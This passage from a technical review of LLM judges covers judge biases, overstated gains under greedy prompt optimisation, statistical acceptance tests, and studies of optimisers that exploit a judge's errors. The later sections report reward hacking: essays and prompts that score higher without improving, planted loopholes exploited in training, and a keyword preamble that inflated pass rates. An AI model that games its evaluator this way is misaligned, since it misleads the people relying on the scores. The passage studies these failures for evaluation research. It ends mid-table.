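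Judges are steadier at temperature 0, where a model always chooses its most probable next word. Norman and colleagues used this setting throughout, and their judges' reliability over repeated runs averaged 0.943 on MT-Bench, where 1 is perfect. But a judge can repeat the same mistake. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge, at 0.992, yet it favoured one of the two answer positions, choosing it about 69% of the time even though each answer appeared equally often in both. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports a similar problem with judges that give scores instead of choosing between answers. Llama 3 8B scored more consistently than Qwen 2.5 7B (97.3% exact consistency, against 92.3%), but its scores agreed less with human ratings.

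Estimates of how often judges contradict themselves when the answers swap places range from under 10% to nearly 80%:

- In Norman and colleagues' tests, the median judge changed its verdict on 9% of pairs from MT-Bench and 17% from JudgeBench.
- Eight judges in *LLMAdBench* (2026), which concerns advertising in chatbot answers, had an average error of 31.4% after a swap, and the best had 24.4%.
- In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 contradicted itself on 55.6% of pairs in one dataset, and GPT-4o-mini on 78.7% in another.
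- Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found reversals in 55.4% of pairs with four older families of open models. Tossing a coin would produce only 50%, so the order must have influenced the verdicts.

Much of this range probably reflects how similar the answers were. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had judges compare school texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they were to understand. After a swap, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict on 96% of the pairs that were furthest apart in the teachers' ranking, but on only 66% of the closest ones. Brocai and Becker argue that reversals on close pairs do little harm. Gemma 3 4B kept only 22% of its verdicts after a swap, yet its ranking of the 200 texts correlated 0.68 with the teachers', about the same as GPT-5.4-nano, which kept 78%. Their argument holds for sorting a varied collection, but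 an optimiser mostly compares close candidates, so frequent reversals on close pairs are a concern there.

The usual remedy for position bias is to run each comparison in both orders and count a reversal as a tie. This cancels the bias, but Awuni and colleagues point out that it also discards any real preference the judge had in those pairs. Scoring each answer on its own only partly avoids the problem. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested six judges and found that the score can depend on the order in which the rubric lists the possible scores.

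### Length, style and family

Studies disagree on whether judges favour longer answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues had eight recent models answer 620 real questions from doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher, after allowing for the question, the judge and the model that wrote it. The longer answers may have been better, and doctors have not finished reviewing them. But Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges, and in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), long answers gained nothing when judges graded against a rubric. The tasks and measures differ too much for a general conclusion, so a developer should test their own judge for length bias, for instance by padding an answer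 without adding any content.

Testing whether a judge favours its own answers is harder, because those answers may be better. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the full panel also ranked them first. Ansari and colleagues therefore compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave that answer. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The difference was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B, whose answers ranked last. Telling the judges who had written each answer slightly reduced the effect, and removing the rubric hardly changed it.

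Judges seem to favour a familiar style. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, no judge saw its own answers, but an answer still got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same model family than from the other judges. Judges also predicted text from their own family better, giving each token about twice the probability on average. Controlling for this predictability shrank the family effect by 61%, though that doesn't prove that predictability caused the effect.

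Judges can still favour their own output when the criteria are objective. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges whether code would pass particular tests, which a program could check. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time, but it was about 20 times as likely to wrongly say that failing code would pass if the code was its own rather than an unrelated model's. On simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, only two of the 12 judges showed a clear bias. The bias was much stronger in pairwise comparisons than in single scoring, which is another reason not to assume that comparisons are better.

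Some reported self-preference may only reflect how hard the problems are for the judge. A judge that can't solve a problem may accept any model's wrong answer, including its own, so *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) recommends comparing the judge's verdict on its own answer with its verdict on an equally weak answer from another model. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* found no self-preference, but it tested only one model from each of two families. In a loop, the bias matters most when candidates come from different models, or when the judge compares a model's rewrite with a human original. If one model writes all the candidates, the bias should raise their scores by roughly the same amount and leave their order unchanged.

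### What averaging leaves behind

Averaging is the standard answer to an unreliable judge, but what it fixes depends on what one averages over:

| Error | Repeating the same judgement | Swapping the order | Using judges from several families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes between runs | Shrinks | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| Preference for a position | Stays | Cancels, but reversals become ties | Stays if the judges share it |
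| Preference for length or style | Stays | Stays | Stays if the judges share it |
| Preference for its own family | Stays | Stays | Shrinks but doesn't disappear |
| Blindness to a kind of fault | Stays | Stays | Stays if the judges share it |

Running a judge repeatedly can make its verdict worse. If a judge prefers the worse of two answers in 60% of runs, a majority vote over 11 runs picks the worse answer about 75% of the time. Averaging repeated scores breaks many ties, though not always correctly. When Landesberg averaged five scores per answer on 500 requests, the share of requests with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

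Wahi gives three examples of the last row of the table, all from the judge that scored code repositories out of 5. A server program reserved memory inside a busy loop and never released it, so it would eventually crash under load. The judge gave it 4 for robustness and praised its conventional style, while a human expert gave it 1. A user interface component kept listening for events after the program had discarded it, so memory use kept growing. The judge gave it 4 overall and the expert gave it 2. A library had real passwords written into its code and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 and described the error handling as defensive.

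In this last case the judge identified the fault but counted it as a strength, so running it again would probably produce the same verdict. The judge was lenient towards tidy code with faults that appear only when it runs, so fixing such a fault might not raise a candidate's score. Three selected cases can't show how common the problem is, and all of Wahi's judges came from one model family. But the leniency persisted even though two of Wahi's unsuccessful rubric changes had targeted faults like these.

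A judge can also be consistently too harsh. In a contract review, an agent correctly flagged an illegal three-year term with automatic renewal, but the judge failed the agent for not flagging a stray semicolon.

### A test to run first

The following test applies to a loop that chooses among answers. The thresholds are rough, because they rest largely on Landesberg's data.

1. **Collect close alternatives.** Take about 200 real requests and generate four answers to each with the model the loop will use. For a prompt optimiser, use answers produced by different versions of the prompt. Leave out answers that are obviously bad.
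2. **Add planted pairs.** Take 20 or 30 good answers and make two altered copies of each: one with a serious fault but the same polish, and one padded with empty sentences. The faults should be ones that would matter in use, such as a memory leak or an invented figure.
3. **Get independent labels.** Use hidden tests where possible, and otherwise two experts who don't know where the answers came from. Count their disagreements as ties instead of dropping them, because dropping them removes the close pairs. (In Awuni and colleagues' study, two trained annotators agreed on only 66.5% of pairs.)
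4. **Run the judge both ways.** Score every answer singly three times. Also compare all six pairs for each request in both orders, three times each. That is 12 calls per request for single scores and 36 for comparisons. Turn off caching, or the repeats may just return the stored verdict.
5. **Compute the results for each format.** The main ones are recovery with its 95% interval, the within-prompt correlation and the share of ties. The share of verdicts that change on a repeat, and the share that reverse after a swap, help to explain a poor result. For the planted pairs, count how often the judge rates the faulty or padded copy at least as high as the original.

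The number of requests needed depends on what the test is meant to show. Ansari and colleagues calculated that about 114 comparisons give a 90% chance of distinguishing a rate of 65% from a coin toss. That is enough to identify a useless judge, but measuring recovery takes more. Landesberg's interval was about ±6 points with some 500 labelled requests, which implies roughly ±9 points with 200 and ±13 with 100.

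If the interval for recovery includes zero, the project should stop, because the judge may be no better than a random choice. If recovery is clearly above zero but below about 25%, the developer should change the judge, its context or the format, then test again on new requests. Reusing the old requests would favour whichever version happened to suit them. According to Landesberg, selection becomes useful at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4, or a recovery of nearly 50%. A prompt optimiser can work with lower values if it averages over enough requests.

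The planted faults need a stricter rule. If the judge regularly rates a seriously faulty copy as highly as the sound original, the loop shouldn't run until a program or a person checks for that fault, however good the recovery is. If the judge regularly prefers the padded copies, a limit on length may be enough.

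## Deciding which changes to keep when scores are noisy

A judge that passes the tests in the previous section can still mislead an optimiser, because a score from a limited number of examples is partly luck. Most loops keep a candidate if it scores higher than the current version, a rule often called greedy acceptance. Under this rule, measured progress exceeds real progress even if the scorer never makes a mistake.

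Suppose four prompts would each get exactly half of all possible questions right, and a developer tests each on its own random sample of 16. The highest of the four scores will average about 63%. Each individual score is as likely to be too high as too low, but picking the highest introduces a bias, because that prompt probably had easier questions than the others. This bias is called the winner's curse, after auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize the most.

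### How large the overstatement is

Hu and Tang model a single decision, in which an editor writes several candidates and the loop compares each one with the current prompt on the same selection set. For each candidate,

measured gain = true gain + shared error + individual error

The shared error comes from the current prompt. If it happened to do badly on these examples, every candidate looks better than it is by the same amount. That doesn't affect which candidate wins, and it averages out to zero if the examples are new. The individual errors differ between candidates, so picking the highest score favours a candidate with a lucky error. On average, the winner's gain is too high by

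overstatement = κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true gains, and e² is the variance of the individual errors, which equals a per-item variance divided by the number of items. The factor κ grows as more candidates are compared, from 1.03 with four to 1.77 with 16.

Take four candidates with a true spread of 3 points and a per-item variance of 0.05, which corresponds to two equally good candidates disagreeing on 10% of the items:

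16 items: 1.03 × 0.003125 / √(0.0009 + 0.003125) ≈ 0.051, or about 5 points

256 items: 1.03 × 0.000195 / √(0.0009 + 0.000195) ≈ 0.006, or about 0.6 points

The larger set also leads to a better choice. The winner's real lead over the average candidate is 1.5 points with 16 items and 2.8 points with 256.

But the average candidate may be worse than the current prompt. In Hu and Tang's tests, most rewrites after the first were harmful, and the average effect of these later rewrites ranged from −0.2 to −13.5 points, depending on the model and task. Suppose the average rewrite in the example loses 7 points. With 16 items, the winner is still 5.5 points worse than the current prompt on average, but it scores higher 44% of the time (ignoring the shared error), and greedy acceptance would then keep it. With 256 items, a candidate outscores the current prompt only 7% of the time.

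Keeping only the changes that seem to help also biases the measured gains upward, even with a single candidate. If a change lowers the true score by 5 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 5 points, the loop accepts the change about 16% of the time. When it does, the measured gain averages 2.6 points.

Hu and Tang compared the model's estimates with results for changes that greedy loops accepted in their first round. With 16 items, the measured gains were too high by 9.1 points on average, and the model, allowing for the fact that the changes had been accepted, estimated 9.0. With 64 items, the actual overstatement was 3.2 points and the estimate was 3.8. With 256 items, they were 0.1 and 1.3. The model was less accurate for individual tasks. On Banking77, a set of customer messages to a bank, the overstatement with 16 items was 12.9 points, but the model estimated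 7.0.

### Whole runs on a reused selection set

The model covers one decision on new examples, but most loops reuse the same selection set in every round. Hu and Tang therefore ran a pre-registered study, with hypotheses and tests fixed in advance. Small Qwen2.5 models rewrote their own instructions for 20 rounds, with four candidates per round and eight runs per setting. The tasks were Banking77, GSM8K and TREC, which involves sorting questions into 50 types. The failures that the editor saw came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. With greedy acceptance, the results in percentage points were:

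| Model and task | True gain, 16 items | True gain, 256 items | Final score above held-out accuracy, 16 items | Final score above held-out accuracy, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. On Banking77, the score on the 16 items rose by 12.5 points during the run, although the prompts had not improved. A larger selection set clearly increased the true gain on TREC, but the small difference on GSM8K could easily be due to chance.

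Greedy loops accepted harmful changes with either size of set. Held-out accuracy fell after 28% of accepted changes with 16 items and 33% with 256. The larger set did reduce the share of changes that cost 1.8 points or more, from 19% to 11%. (Smaller effects are within the held-out set's own margin of error.)

Reusing the same examples may also protect against harmful changes. Once a lucky prompt is accepted, later candidates have to beat its inflated score. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in. It could block some real improvements, but it could still help when most rewrites are harmful. In one small test, drawing new examples every round doubled the number of accepted changes, and the true gain was 14.4 points, compared with 21.3 when examples were reused.

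Lock-in may help explain why none of the stricter rules in the study beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. One rule, select-then-confirm, picks a winner on half of the selection set and keeps it only if it also wins on the other half. Another uses a pilot run to estimate how good rewrites usually are, and discounts the measured gains accordingly. With 16 items, these two rules ended 1.6 and 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average, though neither difference was statistically significant. The third, McNemar's test, accepts a candidate only if it wins on significantly more items than it loses. With 16 items, it accepted only three changes in 16 runs on TREC, and ended 7.4 points below greedy acceptance with the 1.5B model and 12.3 points below with the 7B model. A strict rule on a small set evidently rejects the valuable first rewrite along with the harmful later ones.

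A stricter rule did help with single decisions on new examples. With 16 items, the average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points, while the rule based on a pilot run raised it by 0.28. But a rule that improves single decisions may not improve a whole run.

### GEPA and MIPROv2

GEPA and MIPROv2 both choose the prompt they return by its score on a selection set. Hu and Tang ran them with Qwen3.5-4B doing the tasks and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model writing the prompts. GEPA had a budget of 1,000 evaluations. The gains, again in percentage points, were:

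| Optimiser and task | Reported, 16 items | True, 16 items | Reported, 256 items | True, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

When GEPA tested prompts on 16 items, its reported gain on TREC was twice the real one. The prompts were no worse than those it found with 256 items, because testing on fewer items left enough of the budget for about 40 calls to rewrite prompts, rather than three to five. MIPROv2 chose from almost the same instructions in both conditions, so the larger set helped it choose better and doubled its true gain on TREC.

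The overstatement matters most when little room for improvement is left. Starting from a prompt that GEPA had already optimised, further runs with 16 items reported gains of 25 points on both TREC and Banking77. The true gains were 1.6 and 4.1. (GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so they don't have this bias.)

All these tasks used a fixed rule to compare an answer with a known label or number. A judge would add its own noise. If random judging errors doubled the per-item variance in the worked example, the overstatement would rise from 5.1 to 7.6 points with 16 items, and from 0.6 to 1.1 with 256.

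A judge's errors also affect which prompt wins. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) describes a search that compares 20 prompts in pairs. The search found the best prompt by the fourth round when the judge was perfect. With a language model as judge, its choice rose to second place on one task but stayed around sixth to eighth on a geometry task, even with extra rounds. Using a stronger judge, Claude 4.5, improved the result on the geometry task.

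### More items or more judgements

The obvious remedy is a larger selection set, but this requires proportionally more evaluations. Testing four candidates in each of 20 rounds takes 1,280 evaluations with 16 items and 20,480 with 256.

Repeating each judgement is less effective. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, gives a formula for the error when a benchmark compares systems by their judged scores. It applies equally well to candidates:

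error variance = A / items + B / judges + C / (items × judges) + R / (items × judges × repeats)

A is variation that arises because some candidates suit some items better, and B is variation that arises because some judges favour some candidates. C covers a judge's reaction to a particular candidate on a particular item, and R is random variation between runs. Repeats reduce only R, and extra items do not reduce B. Anand estimated that, with single scores from one current judge, reliability on MT-Bench could not exceed 0.80 out of 1, however many questions the benchmark had. Comparing answers in pairs, in both orders, made B almost negligible.

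Suppose the choice of items and the judge's random errors each contribute a per-item variance of 0.05. With one judgement on each of 16 items, the individual error has a standard deviation of 7.9 points. Judging each answer 11 times, the average number Yagubyan's small judges needed for a stable majority, reduces it to 5.8 points. Spreading those 176 judgements over 176 different items reduces it to 2.4 points.

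The extra items also need answers, so repeating the judgement of the same answer makes more sense when answers are expensive to generate, or when the loop is optimising a single answer and has no other items. Even then, it may be better to generate new answers. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), scores varied 1.6 to 3.1 times as much between repeated answers from the same model as between repeated judgements of the same answer. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains that new answers to the same questions don't remove the noise from the choice of questions.

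Two refinements can reduce error in the scores without raising the cost of judging. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, repeat the scoring more often for answers whose scores vary most, which reduces the largest errors compared with spreading the repeats evenly. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports that using fewer items and more kinds of judge lowered the standard error on a safety benchmark by 9%.

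### Statistical acceptance tests

*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) replaces greedy acceptance with a betting game. It compares the candidate with the current prompt one item at a time, ignoring items that both get right or both get wrong. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets half of it on the candidate each time, so a win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. If the stake reaches 20, the loop accepts the candidate. For a candidate that is no better than the current prompt, the bets are fair at best, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. This limit holds even if the test stops early, so the loop can save evaluations when the answer is clear.

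PACE accepts a candidate after eight wins in a row, but a candidate with one loss needs ten wins. On a set of 16 items, two similar prompts may get different results on only two or three, so PACE would accept almost no candidates.

Shawn tested PACE with 40 selection items and small Qwen models. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a large, real improvement. Greedy acceptance kept about three changes per run, and 30 to 42% of them did not help on separate examples. PACE kept only the real improvement and used about 18% fewer evaluations. In another experiment, no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied randomly. Greedy acceptance kept 13 to 21 changes per run, and at least 72% of them were false improvements. PACE kept fewer than one change per run.

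PACE's drawback is that it misses small gains. When the planted instruction was milder and removing it was worth about 18 points, PACE gained 14. Its guarantee also holds only when it tests one candidate at a time on new items, so choosing the best of four first, or reusing items, invalidates it. For single decisions with 16 items, Hu and Tang found that PACE gained only 0.02 points on average, and it beat greedy acceptance mainly by rejecting changes. With 128 items, PACE gained 0.43 points and greedy acceptance gained 0.50. The pre-registered runs did not include PACE.

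Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report much better results for whole runs in *SAGE: A Statistical Acceptance Gate for Self-Evolving Agents*. (This SAGE is unrelated to the prompt optimiser of the same name.) Their rule accepts a candidate only if its wins reliably outnumber its losses and it stays within a limit on how many previously solved items it breaks. With the same budget as greedy acceptance, the rule had the higher final score in all 20 combinations of benchmark and model, and raised one mathematics score from 34.15 to 48.78.

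The results may conflict with Hu and Tang's because the loops edit different kinds of text. SAGE revises a document of working rules for an agent, where a bad edit can break much that already works, whereas Hu and Tang started from one-sentence instructions that were easy to improve. Wang, Xia and colleagues also tuned how strict their test was, while Hu and Tang's McNemar test used the conventional 5% significance level. For single decisions on TREC, Hu and Tang found that levels of 20 to 50% worked better, so a developer who uses such a test should tune it on a pilot run.

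A guarantee can cover a whole run on a reused selection set, but it demands strong evidence for each change. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes REUSE, which limits the editor's feedback to whether the loop accepted a candidate. Each decision then reveals very little about the selection set, and REUSE can divide its permitted error among all possible sequences of decisions. With eight candidates per round and a total error of 5%, each comparison in the first round gets an error allowance of about 1 in 640. By round 100, after five accepted changes, the allowance is about 6 in 10²¹, so the loop can accept a candidate only if the evidence for it is overwhelming.

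In 200-round experiments on improving machine-learning programs, REUSE eliminated false improvements, which made up as many as 20.7% of accepted changes under other rules. Its final performance was about the same as that of the best alternatives, so its benefit is confidence in each change. It needed 2,000 to 10,000 selection items. The editor also can't see critiques of those items, so any written feedback has to come from other examples.

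Larger sets also help when the acceptance test is less demanding. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) shows that, for its own acceptance test, the loss from rejecting good changes shrinks exponentially as the validation set grows. Acceptance tests therefore complement larger selection sets but are a poor substitute for them.

### Correcting the reported gain

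A loop can also keep its greedy rule and correct only the gain it reports. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes SIREN, which starts after the search has finished. It requires scoring a fixed shortlist of candidates on a separate pool of items, but the search doesn't have to run again. SIREN splits the pool in half ten times, each time using one half to set the candidates' weights and the other to score the weighted mixture. It then averages the results and calculates a confidence interval.

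On mathematics and law questions, the best candidate's score on the pool averaged 1 to 3 points above the reference value, while SIREN's estimate was within 0.2 points of it. But the reference value used SIREN's own weighting, which is nearly even across candidates. A candidate with 40% accuracy gets only 52.5% of the weight against a rival with 30%. A developer who plans to use only the best candidate needs to know that candidate's own accuracy. When Xu, Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target on new data, the average errors were almost equal, at 0.22 points for the best candidate's score and 0.24 for SIREN. SIREN's main advantage is therefore that it provides an interval that accounts for the selection.

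Hu and Tang's audit set is simpler and cheaper. After 19 rounds, they scored the starting prompt and the current prompt on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of what the loop needs with 16 selection items. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error of the reported gain, in percentage points:

| How the loop estimates its gain | 16 selection items | 64 selection items | 256 selection items |
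|---|---|---|---|
| Its own selection score | 15.5 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| Its own score, shrunk according to the model | 10.7 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| An audit set of 64 items | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |

With 16 selection items, the audit removed an average overstatement of 10.8 points and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. Shrinking the score needs no extra evaluations and removes most of the average bias, but it leaves large errors on individual tasks. With 256 selection items, the loop's own score was more accurate than the small audit, though still 1.8 points too high on average. The audit's typical error of 5.7 points is about as large as a typical gain, so confirming an improvement of a few points would take a few hundred audit items.

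An audit corrects for lucky selection but not for a biased judge. If the same judge scores the audit items, a prompt tuned to the judge's biases will do well on those too. But 128 answers are few enough for people or hidden tests to score, even when the loop has to rely on a judge.

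## How prompt and answer optimisers exploit a judge's errors

A judge's biases don't average out over repeated scoring as random errors do, and an optimiser can exploit them without changing any weights or trying to deceive the judge. If a phrase the judge favours, such as the self-praise in the earlier example, appears in one candidate and raises its score, the optimiser can keep it.

The problem tends to get worse as a loop continues. Early on, the optimiser has many real improvements to find. Once these become rare, a change that raises the score is more likely to exploit one of the judge's errors.

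### Which errors an optimiser can reach

A judge's error matters only if the optimisation method can produce the outputs that the error favours. For example, a judge that overrates answers in Latin does no harm if no candidate contains any Latin. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi compares training, selection and prompt rewriting on this basis.

A method that can move a model only slightly from its original behaviour can be more dangerous than one that can move it much further. Wahi gives an example with three outputs, X, Y and Z, which start out equally likely and are equally worthless. The judge wrongly scores Y as 1 and the others as 0. One method can change the probabilities to 70% for X and 15% each for Y and Z. Another can only change them to 33% for X, 40% for Y and 27% for Z. The first change is about 20 times as large as the second (0.280 against 0.013) by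 the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. But it makes Y less likely, so an optimiser would reject it. The second change raises the judge's average score from 0.33 to 0.40, with no gain in quality.

For best-of-n selection, in which the judge picks one of n answers, there is a limit on how far behaviour can move. Wahi cites a bound that Beirami and colleagues proved in 2025:

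KL divergence ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

4 answers: 1.39 − 0.75 = 0.64

16 answers: 2.77 − 0.94 ≈ 1.84

Best-of-n sampling can make an answer at most n times as likely. If the model writes a certain exploit once in 1,000 answers, best-of-4 returns it at most 0.4% of the time and best-of-16 at most 1.6%.

The bound limits the change in behaviour, but the damage depends on where the judge's errors are. Wahi illustrates this with five possible answers, whose probabilities are 50%, 30%, 16%, 3.5% and 0.5%. Their true qualities, from 0 to 1, are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. Judge 1 greatly overrates the two rarest answers, giving them 0.92 and 1. Judge 2 greatly overrates the commonest one, giving this worthless answer 0.9. Otherwise both judges are accurate to within 0.1. Wahi's formula gives these averages:

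| Answers per request | Limit on KL divergence | Judge 1: score | Judge 1: true quality | Judge 2: score | Judge 2: true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

With Judge 1, selection doubles the quality before the rare overrated answers start to win. With Judge 2, four answers per request are enough to ruin the results, because the overrated answer is nearly always among them. Capping n therefore protects against rare exploits but not common ones.

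Prompt rewriting has no comparable limit, since one added line can change every answer. If a system rewrites the prompt and then selects among answers, the bound applies only to the selection. If a new prompt makes the exploit from the earlier example appear in one answer in 10 instead of one in 1,000, and the judge always prefers answers that contain it, best-of-16 returns the exploit 81% of the time.

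Training experiments give direct evidence that a model is more likely to exploit a judge's error if it already produces answers that trigger it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small Qwen model against judges that accepted certain patterns of worthless answer, such as a lone "{". The model almost never produced these patterns naturally, so the researchers planted them beforehand. It exploited a judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest product of two rates: how often the model produced it at the start of training, and how often the judge accepted it. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that pattern in six of the 12. The same product should matter in best-of-n selection, where an exploit also has to appear before the judge can reward it.

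### Essays that improved only for the judge

Repeated rewriting can exploit a judge without any training, as an experiment with essays showed. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a model revise 23 human-written college application essays over five rounds. In each round, one copy of the model scored the essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and another copy rewrote it. GPT-3.5 played both roles in half of the runs and GPT-4 in the other half. Each role could see either one or three previous rounds, which made four settings and 92 runs per model.

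The researchers then hired 23 people with humanities backgrounds to score the essays using the same rubric. Three people scored each essay, and nobody saw more than one version from the same run.

With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores started close to the human scores and rose well above them, while the human scores had fallen by the last round. Human raters saw steady improvement only in grammar and punctuation. On the other criteria (depth, detail and style), the essays stopped improving after one round or got worse.

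One of the published GPT-3.5 runs shows which edits the judge rewarded in an essay about a student who learns to lead a school choral speaking team. The first rewrite mostly rephrased existing sentences. For example, "It was raining very heavily" became part of "I trudged through the heavy rain". The judge's score for details rose from 5 to 8. The judge's next feedback was to reflect more deeply on how the experience had shaped the writer's leadership. The editor reworded the opening and added two closing sentences saying that the experience had taught the importance of trust and influenced the writer's leadership style. The score for depth rose from 7 to 9. In the next round the essay stayed the same, but the score for details fell from 9 to 7, so some of the change in scores was noise.

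A weak judge explains only part of the inflation. GPT-3.5's scores were close to the human ones when it saw each essay without the earlier rounds. Inflation was clear when the judge and the editor could see the same number of rounds, and greater with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both copies of the model to misread the rubric in the same way. Each setting had only 23 essays, so the result doesn't prove that different histories prevent inflation. GPT-4 also inflated its scores, but less, and the human scores of its essays were rising by the end.

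Even in more recent models, a judge's score can also depend on what it is shown of earlier rounds. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with and without a note saying that the text was a revision and giving a random earlier score below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores with the note. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by an average of 0.71 points, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points. In a follow-up test, telling the judge to disregard the note did not reduce the effect. Since every planted score was low, this kind of anchoring can't explain why the essay scores rose.

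Another 2024 study, *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* by Alexander Pan and colleagues, describes a different kind of failure. They report that repeatedly refining tweets for an audience of simulated humans made the tweets more engaging but also more toxic. The loop may have improved exactly what it measured, but the measure left out toxicity, so a more accurate judge of engagement wouldn't have helped.

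### Evidence from newer models

No one seems to have directly repeated the essay experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest newer test is Kim's (2026) *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite turned images of tables into web-page code, and the same model judged the result, listed errors and revised the code seven times. A fixed formula compared each version with the correct table on a scale from 0 to 1, but the loop had no access to this score.

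On 476 tables from financial reports, the average score fell from 0.792 to 0.772. Revision made 42% of the tables worse and 24% better. On 272 tables from other documents, the average barely changed, but some tables got much better and others much worse. When the judge picked the best of the eight versions of each financial table, its choices were worse on average than the first attempts, although better versions existed.

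In a typical failure, a section label was correctly placed in an ordinary cell in the first column. The judge's feedback was that this obscured the table's hierarchy, so the editing model turned the label into a full-width heading. Many web designers would probably prefer the heading, but it didn't match the reference. The judge and the editing model seem to share a preference, much as Pan and colleagues suspected with the essays. Some of the measured loss may therefore reflect different conventions rather than worse tables.

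The judge's comments weren't the main cause of the loss, since replacing them with a general request to improve the table led to the same average loss across 99 tables. Asking a model to revise something that is already right can be enough to damage it. The result is less stable than the large sample suggests, because an average loss in a smaller related experiment did not recur when Kim later ran similar conditions.

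In *Vibe Patenting*, Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol draft patent applications for nine inventions and revise them over several rounds, with either a judge's report or only a request to improve the draft. The judge scored five aspects of each draft from 1 to 10. With the model's fastest setting, the average score rose from 5.43 to 6.71 with the reports and to 6.33 without them. With a slower setting that allowed more reasoning, it rose from 6.26 to 7.18 with the reports and to 6.73 without them. The reports therefore added about 0.4 points, as scored by the same judge that wrote them.

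To check the judge, a patent attorney scored 22 drafts. The attorney's overall scores correlated well with the judge's (0.72), but were 1.85 points lower on average. Agreement also varied greatly between the five aspects:

| Aspect | Correlation with the attorney | Judge's score minus the attorney's |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the figures | 0.83 | +2.61 |
| Technical disclosure | 0.62 | +3.41 |
| Readiness for filing | 0.21 | +1.57 |
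| Strength of the claims | 0.10 | +0.06 |
| Resilience to the patent office's objections | 0.04 | +1.58 |

The judge gave higher scores to drafts with better figures, but its scores for claims, which define what a patent protects, had almost no relation to the attorney's. If a loop raises the average of the five scores, a client can't tell from that whether the patent has become stronger. Koike-Akino and colleagues acknowledge that a higher score from the judge doesn't establish that a professional would see an improvement. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the loop exploited the judge or that it improved the patents.

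### Four failures in production

Experiments like these test one suspected weakness at a time. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi describes what went wrong over several months of running prompt-optimisation loops for contract review, legal compliance and code quality. Four of the failures produced better scores without better work:

| Failure | What was at fault | Reported result | What had happened |
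|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword preamble | The judge | Pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0% | The agent found defects no more precisely than before |
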